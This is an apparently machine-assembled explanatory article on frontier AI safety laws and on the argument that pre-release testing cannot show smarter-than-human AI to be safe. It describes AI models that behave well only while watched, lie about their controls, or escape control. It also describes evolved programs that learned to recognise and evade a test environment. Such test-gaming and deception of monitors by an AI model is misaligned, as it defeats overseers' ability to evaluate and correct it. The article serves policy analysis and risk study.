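# Whether safety requirements before release can work against AI smarter than humans

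## What do frontier AI laws require before a model is released?

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's legislature passed an early one in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws, the European Union has rules for the same class of model, and several bills are before the United States Congress. Developers must meet many of these duties before releasing a model. They have to test the model, write down how they will manage the dangers and, under some of the laws and bills, let outsiders check the work. People who study AI risk disagree about whether such duties can protect anyone from systems more capable than the humans who test them, and the disagreement depends partly on what the laws contain.

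A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Lawmakers cannot measure a model's capability before it exists, so they define the term by the computing power used in training, the cost of training, or the developer's revenue, which a company knows early. The most common threshold is 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as an addition. A *frontier bill* is a bill or law that imposes safety duties on developers of these models, and a *pre-deployment measure* is anything a developer must do before releasing one.

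*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including in situations it wasn't trained or tested on. A coding assistant that writes sound programs while engineers are watching but deliberately inserts errors when they aren't is capable but badly aligned. *Smarter-than-human AI* is AI that outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work. When the margin is large, it is usually called "superintelligence".

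Developers test capability and alignment separately. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, for example whether it can find a working attack on a piece of software. An *alignment evaluation* tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice, for example when evaluators give it a hard task and leave open an easy way to cheat. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and whoever writes it carries the burden of proof. In some countries, the operators of nuclear plants and railways have to write one.

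The frontier bills impose four kinds of duty: to disclose, to take reasonable care, to submit to an outside audit, and to stop when an authority orders it. Four texts cover most of the range. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by Senator Scott Wiener, passed both houses in August 2024 and was vetoed a month later. SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor, became law in September 2025. The third text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), formally H.R. 9925. The fourth is a draft that the AI company Anthropic has shown members of Congress, which the law firm Baker Botts described in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The texts differ in whom they cover and in how large a disaster must be to count.

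| Text | Models or developers covered | Harm that counts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Training above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Mass casualties; for cyberattacks and a model's own criminal conduct, also $500 million of damage | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million of yearly revenue | Death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage | In force since January 2026 |
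| FRONTIER Act | Training above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties from $1 billion and again from $10 billion of AI spending over three years, with revenue tests beside them | As in SB 53 | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft | Very large models whose developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | As in SB 53 | Private draft |

### Disclosure

SB 1047 set out the duty to disclose in detail. Before training began, the developer had to write a "safety and security protocol" that described its protections, its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The testing procedure had to address the risk that someone would later modify the model. The protocol had to be specific enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the state's Attorney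 General the full text on request. Before release, it had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing one of the disasters the bill covered, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them.

SB 53 keeps the disclosure requirements and drops much of the rest. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office in the weeks before the governor signed the bill, large companies must publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with redactions, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. One type of incident concerns alignment directly. If a developer catches a model lying about how well its controls are working, and the lie materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, the developer must report it. Wiener's office called this requirement a world first. It also contrasted the bill with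 the European Union's AI Act, under which companies submit their safety plans privately to a government agency.

New York's RAISE Act is a similar law that mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

The FRONTIER Act would apply this approach at the federal level. Developers would have to publish a report on each frontier model, including the results of the risk assessments their own plans called for. Larger developers would also have to publish their plans, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set the plans' minimum contents by regulation. A developer that knowingly misled readers of the report would face a penalty of up to $1 million per day of violation. The report would be due "before, or concurrently with" deployment,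 so a company could publish it on the day of release, leaving outsiders no time to read it and object beforehand.

Senator Mark Warner introduced a milder proposal, the Secure AI Development Act, in the same week of July 2026. It would establish a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, with a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

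### Reasonable care

A company can publish an honest account of a poor safety plan. A duty of care is meant to cover the quality of the plan and of the company's conduct. Negligence law ordinarily requires reasonable care. To apply that standard, a court considers what a sensible developer would have done in the same position.

SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing an "unreasonable risk" of the disasters it covered. If the risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation. A court judging the developer's care would consider the quality of its safety plan, whether it had followed the plan, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how the plan compared with those of developers of comparably powerful models. None of these considerations was conclusive, but the comparison would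 have helped a company that did what its rivals did, even if no company had a reliable method.

Earlier versions of SB 1047 required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, but late amendments lowered this to reasonable care. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that developers would therefore not have to prove anything or prevent every harm. The Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones, but only if the violation had done harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Otherwise, the main remedy was a court order.

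The bill required a senior officer of the company to sign a statement of compliance each year, assessing the risk that following the safety plan would not be enough to prevent a disaster. It gave no method for making that assessment and, apart from the general ban on unreasonable risk, set no level of risk at which the company had to stop.

Governor Gavin Newsom gave a different reason for rejecting the bill. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he warned of a "false sense of security" because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he also objected that the bill ignored whether a system would operate in a high-risk setting. Both objections concern which systems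 the bill would cover, and a supporter could meet them by widening its scope. Neither concerns whether the required tests would work on the models it did cover.

The Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations of SB 53, but the law does not bring back the general duty of care. Wiener's office stressed that the act imposes no new liability for harms that AI systems cause.

### Outside audit

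An auditor may check whether a company followed its safety plan, much as in an ordinary compliance audit, or may judge whether the plan is good enough. To judge the plan, the auditor needs its own view of what makes a model safe.

SB 1047 would have required a yearly independent compliance audit from January 2026. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. Two California bills deal with the auditors. An early version of SB 813, from 2025, allowed private bodies designated by the state to certify AI models, and the 2025 version of AB 1405 required AI auditors to register with a state agency and follow rules of conduct.

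Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must hire an auditor every year to check whether the developer has followed its own plan. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion of AI spending must also retain an "independent verification organisation", a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. The assessor judges whether the developer's plan, governance and safeguards are adequate, and reports at least every six months. It covers the developer's internal use of its models as well as their release to customers.

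The bill provides for assessors' methods becoming outdated. An applicant for an assessor's licence must set out the benchmarks and methods it will use and explain how they will keep pace with changes in frontier models. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only on finding every element of this plan adequate, and must revoke it if new technology makes the methods obsolete. These rules protect against an assessor who falls behind the state of the art, but the bill has no provision for models that outpace even the best available methods. In that case, the Under Secretary would have nobody better to license. The assessor is also immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless it committed wilful misconduct, so fear of damages would do little to make it cautious.

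Anthropic's draft also relies on outside evaluators. They would register with the Department of Commerce, regularly review each developer and its models, and report within 72 hours any imminent risk of the kinds the draft lists.

Companies have also accepted a form of audit without a law requiring it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026).

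### The power to stop a model

SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before it began training, which meant halting the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The duty did not cover copies held by others. As thezvi observed, this exempted models whose developers publish the weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then download and run, even though no one can recall those models. The company would have decided whether to shut down unless the Attorney General persuaded a court to intervene.

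The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from one of the bill's two lead authors, the Secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding, last 90 days, and be renewable only on a fresh finding. The company could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Defying an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day,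 and wilful defiance would be a crime.

The bill lets the Secretary stop a model even if nobody knows how to make it safe. The Secretary must apply any published technical methods the department has, but may act if there are none. The Secretary may also issue an order when no corrective action is available. However, somebody must recognise the danger while there is still time to act.

Anthropic's draft would make it harder for the government to block a model. According to Baker Botts, the government could do so only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above the thresholds in the table, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and the courts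 review the order afterwards. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* put the threshold for human harm at killing or "injuring" more than 50 people, while Baker Botts has "seriously injuring", which is narrower. Baker Botts added that none of the incidents leading AI companies had recently disclosed had caused damage on this scale.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, as a last resort, require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

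Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced another bill of this kind, the AI Kill Switch Act, in the House on 23 July 2026. In *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), the law firm Faegre Drinker presented the bill as a response to hacks by rogue models. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI had acknowledged that its system was behind an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

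### Where the federal bills stand

None of the federal proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act, which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, was introduced and sent to two House committees on 23 July. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote on a combined AI bill was possible in December.

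In the November elections, Democrats won both chambers of the Congress that meets in January 2027, and the bill will lapse if it has not passed by then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

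Trahan's rewrite would also override only those state laws that are less strict than the federal one. As introduced, the act bars states from imposing new duties of their own on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, and Trahan's office named SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of laws it targeted. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws as well. American developers could therefore face stricter duties in 2027 than they do now, or federal rules similar to the state rules they replace.

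### What a developer must prove about alignment

Almost none of these texts contains a rule on what a developer must be able to prove about a model's alignment, though the harms they list include failures of alignment. SB 1047 counted mass casualties from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The FRONTIER Act counts a model that evades its developer's control, and it makes deception against the developer's monitoring a reportable incident. To know before release whether a model would behave this way, a developer needs alignment evaluations whose results hold outside the test. Neither bill names such an evaluation, sets a result that a model has to reach, or requires a safety case. SB 1047 had developers consider "industry best practices" and guidance from standards bodies, and the FRONTIER Act has them explain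 how they incorporate "widely-accepted" methods, so the standard in both depends on what the field can do at the time.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to setting a general test. An assessor would judge a developer's safeguards acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. For a misuse risk such as help with a biological weapon, capability evaluations provide at least part of the answer, because a model that cannot give such help poses little risk of this kind. For alignment, the assessor would need to estimate the probability that a capable model will act against its developer's intentions in untested circumstances. The bill leaves the method to the assessor's licence application and the Under Secretary's regulations. An assessor must report any limits on its ability to judge the developer's plan, but the bill does not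 specify what happens if the assessor cannot tell whether the safeguards are acceptable.

If the developer cannot show that its model is aligned, and the government cannot show that it is dangerous, the developer may release it, because the government carries the burden of proof. The Secretary of Commerce has to justify an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, and under Anthropic's draft the department has to go to a judge. California's Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that a risk was unreasonable.

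## What is the argument that these requirements will fail?

The frontier bills mostly require developers to use the best available methods for judging a model's alignment. Those methods may not work on AI more capable than the people testing it, and a legislature cannot create better methods by requiring them. People usually present only parts of this argument, which in full has four premises and a conclusion.

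1. AI is on course to exceed people at nearly all intellectual tasks.
2. Methods for aligning such systems, and for checking whether they are aligned, advance more slowly than the systems' capabilities.
3. A legal requirement can demand only what somebody knows how to do.
4. When AI is that capable, a failure of alignment may leave no chance to correct it.

Therefore, pre-deployment measures will not protect people from smarter-than-human AI.

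Suppose a law requires a developer to run the best existing alignment evaluation on a model that outperforms every human expert, and the model behaves perfectly. If the evaluation can't distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves well only while people are watching, the result provides almost no evidence that the model is safe. The developer has then obeyed the law in full without making the public any safer.

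### Which premises the conclusion needs

If AI never exceeds people at most tasks (premise 1), the conclusion may still be true, but nobody has to worry about it.

Premise 2 is about how fast alignment progresses, but the conclusion depends on whether methods that work on smarter-than-human AI exist by the time somebody builds it. That also depends on how far ahead or behind the methods started relative to the systems they have to check, so slow progress could be enough and fast progress could be too little.

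Premise 3 is the most open to challenge. A legislature can't make a company use a method that nobody has invented, but it can forbid the company to release a model until somebody invents one. Medicines regulators work this way. A company that can't show that a new drug is safe may not sell it, even if nobody else could show it either. So the premise holds for duties to test, publish and follow best practice, which make up most of the frontier bills, but not for a rule that forbids release without proof of safety. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order is an exception among the bills' provisions, because it doesn't depend on a method that has yet to be invented. The argument is therefore stronger against the current bills than against regulation in general.

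Premise 4 separates AI from industries that became safe through experience. Aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes. If people could recover from the first serious failure of a smarter-than-human system, lawmakers could fix a requirement that had missed the danger, and it could then be useful.

The four premises together don't establish that a disaster will happen, because a system that nobody can show to be safe may be safe anyway. Predicting a disaster also requires believing that AI built with present methods will probably be misaligned. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects any fixed estimate of that kind, and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve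 most of the practical problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful operation will be enough for superintelligence.

### "They do nothing" and "they are not enough"

The conclusion has a strong version, that the requirements do nothing against smarter-than-human AI, and a weak version, that they are not enough. The strong version also assumes that a requirement is useful only if it shows a system to be safe, which is doubtful. Even without a working test of alignment, a requirement could delay a release or help the government learn how capable the newest models are. Someone who accepts only the weak version can support every frontier AI bill in Congress and still think more is needed.

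Published statements mostly support the weak version. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that safety advocates, including his own company, had concentrated on transparency laws, export controls on chips and data collection. He conceded that these measures were "not enough", but said they had seemed to be all that was possible. The lead lawmakers behind three state frontier AI laws appear to agree. In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they asked AI companies to work together to eliminate the risk of a catastrophe from building highly capable systems before solving alignment. Presumably they don't think their laws have already removed that risk.

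Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield come closer to the strong version. They work at the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). As Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported, they argued on 30 November that regulating models case by case is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They were responding to a proposal from Amodei that would let the government block unsafe models, so their objection applies to more than disclosure laws. They also warned that such a system could leave companies continuing dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", in which case the requirement could itself do harm. Their warning is about models that regulators would examine and approve, unlike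 Governor Newsom's warning of false security, which was about the models that SB 1047 left out.

### MIRI's case

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has defended premises 1, 2 and 4 at length. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, presented them in his November 2023 statement to the *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He wrote that developers would probably soon build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and that progress wouldn't stop there. He observed that when scientists automate a task such as chess, computers quickly and permanently overtake the best humans. MIRI judged that humanity was "nowhere near solving" alignment after more than a decade of research. Bourgon thought that a large effort, possibly over several generations, would eventually succeed, but that time was running short.

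Bourgon's recommendations fit only the weak version. He wanted an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. "In the meantime", he suggested, Congress could require companies to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the federal AI Safety Institute, which could have the power to stop development in an emergency. He also pointed out that a badly drafted requirement could backfire. A recent executive order made developers report the results of any evaluations they ran, but it was unclear whether they had to run any. If companies only had to report results, they would have a reason not to test.

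MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay first posted online in early 2025, makes the longer case. MIRI argues that AI won't stop at human level, citing the board game Go, in which AI went in a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. It also argues that developers "grow" their models by training and can't choose or inspect the resulting goals. The most important alignment technique at the time rewarded a model for answers that human evaluators rated highly. MIRI expects this technique to fail when the evaluators can no longer follow the model's work. It adds that many of the problems that matter for superintelligence don't arise in weaker systems, so researchers would have to solve them on the "first critical try".

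In the essay, MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would find a solution, because few people can tell a sound alignment proposal from a fatal one. The people offering proposals also have strong incentives to overstate how promising the proposals are, both to regulators and to themselves. A government that licenses outside assessors under the FRONTIER Act would have to make much the same judgement about the assessors' methods. If MIRI is right, the government might license an assessor with a bad method even if a good method existed.

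MIRI concludes that the world should halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers can align it. It considers domestic oversight in the United States insufficient, even if a few allies copy it. As a first step, it wants governments to create an "off switch" by tracking the hardware used for advanced AI and confining the work to a limited number of monitored sites. They could then shut projects down or impose a general ban.

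MIRI has nevertheless tried to strengthen milder rules. In comments on a federal framework associated with Senator Mitt Romney, MIRI (2024) asked that it cover risks from a model's own autonomy, such as attempts to copy itself out of its developer's control or to manipulate its operators. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by a member of MIRI's governance team, discussed a Senate bill that would require developers to give the Department of Energy detailed information about an advanced system before deploying it. The piece called the bill "a big step in the right direction" but said it would not by itself prevent the premature development of superintelligence. The main gap it identified within the United States was that the duty to disclose began only at deployment, leaving out training and internal use.

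MIRI still held this position in November 2026, when its employee Aaron Scher told TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that companies are trying to build superintelligent AI and "we don't know how to do that safely". He said that with current methods and understanding, it would go "catastrophically wrong". MIRI is far more pessimistic than most researchers. Scher described the median view in a survey by the research group AI Impacts as about a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone if development continues. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. A reader can accept all four premises and still find the lower figure more plausible.

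### Before and after

Premise 4 needs a reason why developers couldn't learn from tests on weaker systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI give one in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development at the point where AI becomes able to kill everyone, or to resist correction, if it prefers to. They argue that developers have to align the AI before that point, because a failure afterwards is final. But the alignment has to hold after that point, in conditions where nobody could have tested it.

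They compare this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. One might first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his position. But the townspeople are watching and can still overpower him and refuse him the real job, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do once he commanded an army.

A developer might try to improve the test by tricking an AI into believing it can take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI that falls for this is less capable than the one that matters, and that a fake weapon differs from a real one that the AI has built and understands in detail. A developer might instead inspect the AI's internal workings and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That prediction would rest on a theory of how the AI thinks, and nobody could test beforehand whether the theory holds when the opportunity is real.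 The AI might also change a great deal as it became superintelligent, or build successors that work differently. Yudkowsky and Soares think a plan to have several superintelligences police one another has the same defect, because it also has to work the first time.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's other comparison, aliens offer humanity great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery but will destroy humanity if the delivery fails. Physicists have just discovered Newton's mechanics, which has passed every test they can devise apart from a few small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. The delivery would fail because the theory breaks down near the speed of light. To prevent the disaster, a regulator would have to refuse permission because of the anomalies, despite the theory's many successful predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a real regulator could tell that it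 had to refuse, which is part of why they want the world to abandon the attempt to build AI smarter than humans.

They acknowledge that engineers, such as designers of space probes, sometimes succeed the first time in conditions they couldn't reproduce, but those engineers had strong predictive theories. The argument is strongest if the change from "before" to "after" is abrupt. If AI systems gain dangerous options gradually, developers will see some real failures while they can still recover, and the final step will be smaller, though still untested. The central disagreement about premise 4 is whether evidence from earlier steps carries over to the final one.

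### Why product safety is a poor model

Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts applied similar reasoning to regulation in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023), before any of the frontier bills existed. Korzekwa described a common kind of proposal in which a company develops a product, somebody evaluates it, and the company either releases it or sends it back for more work. This suits a car, because a faulty brake line is little danger to the public until the car is on the road. Korzekwa argued that it fails for advanced AI, for two reasons.

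One argument is that these requirements will fail because nobody can yet reliably evaluate the safety of a finished AI system. An experiment in digital evolution, in which simple programs copy themselves, mutate and compete, illustrates the problem. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to eliminate mutations that made the programs copy themselves faster. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then began to rise again. The programs had evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test environment and to stop copying themselves there. They were far simpler than a language model and had no intention to deceive, but they evolved this behaviour because the system deleted mutants that failed the test.

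Korzekwa's other reason is that an advanced system can do harm during development and testing, for example by breaking into other computers or manipulating the people who work on it. This reason doesn't depend on premise 2, because even a perfect test would come too late to prevent this harm if a company ran it only at release.

Korzekwa objected to relying on such rules alone, but thought it plausible that effective AI governance would include rules like those for product safety, especially early on.

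### The same premise against SB 1047

Opponents of AI regulation have also cited the immaturity of alignment science. The economist James Broughel did so in *California's SB 1047 Won't Address Existential Risks From AI* (Forbes, June 2024), which criticised a version of the bill that required developers to assess their models for hazardous capabilities and certify that they were safe. "The science of AI alignment is not well developed," Broughel wrote, so a system might behave in unexpected and harmful ways even after the most rigorous assessment. He thought the most sensible requirements were that developers report incidents and be able to shut a model down, though a shutdown switch on an AI system running the electricity grid would also give hackers a target.

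MIRI and Broughel agree about the state of the science, and both conclude that a law like SB 1047 can't remove the danger. They disagree about how close the danger is and how much harm delay would do. Broughel wrote that existential threats from AI are "not obviously imminent", that the benefits are too large to withhold, and that the United States is in a race with China. He thought slowing California's companies could even be counterproductive, since they may be the best hope for building a superintelligence that shares human values. He preferred safety research within military and intelligence agencies, and international cooperation. MIRI expects the danger soon and thinks a failure would be final, so it asks for a halt.

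People who accept that alignment is unsolved have reached different conclusions about policy. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban companies from developing superintelligence, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposed a permanent ban in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He thought a temporary pause might be necessary until ideas about alignment and regulation were much better, and he wanted a dedicated AI agency.

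### An illustration: how headroom runs out

Premises 1 and 2 compare two rates of growth. A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how quickly the difference between them could matter.

The *assurance level* is the highest capability at which existing methods can show a system to be safe. It is an idealised quantity that nobody has measured. Let capability start at C0 and double every dc months, and let the assurance level start at A0 and double every da months. After t months:

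C(t) = C0 × 2^(t/dc)

A(t) = A0 × 2^(t/da)

*Headroom* is the number of doublings by which the assurance level exceeds capability, or log₂(A/C). Dividing A(t) by C(t) and taking the logarithm gives:

h(t) = h0 + t/da − t/dc

The starting headroom is h0 = log₂(A0/C0), where A0 is the initial assurance level and C0 is the initial capability. The assurance level doubles every da months, and capability doubles every dc months. If capability doubles faster, headroom shrinks by 1/dc − 1/da doublings a month and reaches zero after h0 / (1/dc − 1/da) months.

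Suppose existing methods can establish the safety of systems up to twice as capable as today's, so headroom starts at one doubling (h0 = 1). Suppose also that capability doubles every 4 months and the assurance level every 12. Headroom then shrinks by 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6 of a doubling per month and reaches zero after 6 months. By then, capability has risen from 1 to about 2.8 and the assurance level from 2 to about 2.8. After a year, capability is 8 and the assurance level is 4.

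| Case | h0 | dc (months) | da (months) | Headroom gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 4 | 12 | 6 months |
| Methods start two doublings ahead | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 months |
| Assurance level doubles twice as fast | 1 | 4 | 6 | 12 months |
| Assurance level stops rising | 1 | 4 | No doubling | 4 months |
| Capability slows somewhat | 1 | 6 | 12 | 12 months |
| Capability slows to the pace of assurance | 1 | 12 | 12 | Never |

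A better starting position only postpones the date when headroom runs out. Headroom lasts indefinitely only if the assurance level grows at least as fast as capability. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses this reasoning to argue that companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. Amodei later proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without equivalent improvements in safety (reported in Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). In the model, such a rule would stop headroom from shrinking if regulators could measure both capability and the assurance level.

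The model's largest assumption is that capability and assurance can be measured on the same scale. One could measure capability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, and the assurance level by the longest time horizon at which methods can show a system to be safe. But two systems with the same time horizon may differ greatly in how well they recognise tests or hide their reasoning, so the methods may work on one and fail on the other. There would then be no single assurance level to compare with capability.

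The model also treats both growth rates as constant and independent, but rising capability will shorten da if AI systems can do alignment research. A method that has worked on every AI system so far may also fail abruptly when systems learn to recognise the test, and the assurance level would then drop. The starting value, h0, is just as uncertain. Anyone who thinks existing methods can't show even today's systems to be safe should set it below zero.

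### Replies to each premise

Against premise 1, the blogger at Bayesian Investor accepts that human-level AI could lead to superintelligence but rejects MIRI's suggestion that this is nearly inevitable. Against premise 2, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology* predicts that methods for auditing AI and interpreting its internal workings will improve, and some researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research. Against premise 3, *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) proposes that the law govern how companies conduct research and testing while alignment remains unsolved. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock) also responds to this premise, proposing to build up the government's ability to regulate so that it can act when the need becomes clear. Against premise 4, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist,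 considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown.

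## How quickly is the set of tasks AI cannot do shrinking?

Premise 1 is that AI is on course to exceed people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Since 2023, AI systems have improved very quickly on tasks that an evaluator can specify exactly and grade. There are fewer records of how the same systems perform in ordinary work, and these show slower and less even progress. People disagree about when smarter-than-human AI will arrive partly because some put more trust in the results on graded tasks and others in the records from ordinary work.

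### How METR measures a time horizon

Scores on different tests aren't comparable, and models master most tests within a few years, so measuring a long-run trend requires a common unit. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, uses the time a skilled person takes to complete each task as that unit. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR's original study combined three sets of tasks. The easiest set had 66 single-step software tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest had research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours.

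METR runs a model on all the tasks and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. For a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length t at which the formula gives 0.5, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the formula gives 0.8, can be far shorter. METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two values imply that the model's odds of success fall by about a third each time task length doubles.

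A time horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a five-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person five hours. It may also fail at a different kind of task that takes a person half an hour.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
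| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a revised set of tasks. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The last two values come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as it stood in May.

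The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. In the January data, it is 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and 196 days since 2019. METR's earlier estimate was about seven months. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and the AI Futures Project are between 4 and 4.5 months, close to the rate in the headroom illustration above. The horizon grows about 17-fold in a year if it doubles every 89 days, and a little over threefold if it doubles every seven months.

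These differences move the dates by a few years. Getting from 16 hours to a full working year of about 2,000 hours takes seven doublings. Counting from March 2026, a model would reach that length in late 2027 with a doubling time of 89 days, in mid-2028 with four months, and in spring 2030 with seven months.

METR can't check such projections with its current tasks. It calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because finding the 50 per cent point takes enough tasks on both sides of it, and METR has few that take a person more than two working days. Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and validate. Mythos Preview's true horizon could lie anywhere above 16 hours, so METR's series can't show whether growth has since sped up or slowed. In METR's 20 November 2026 update on publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant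 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

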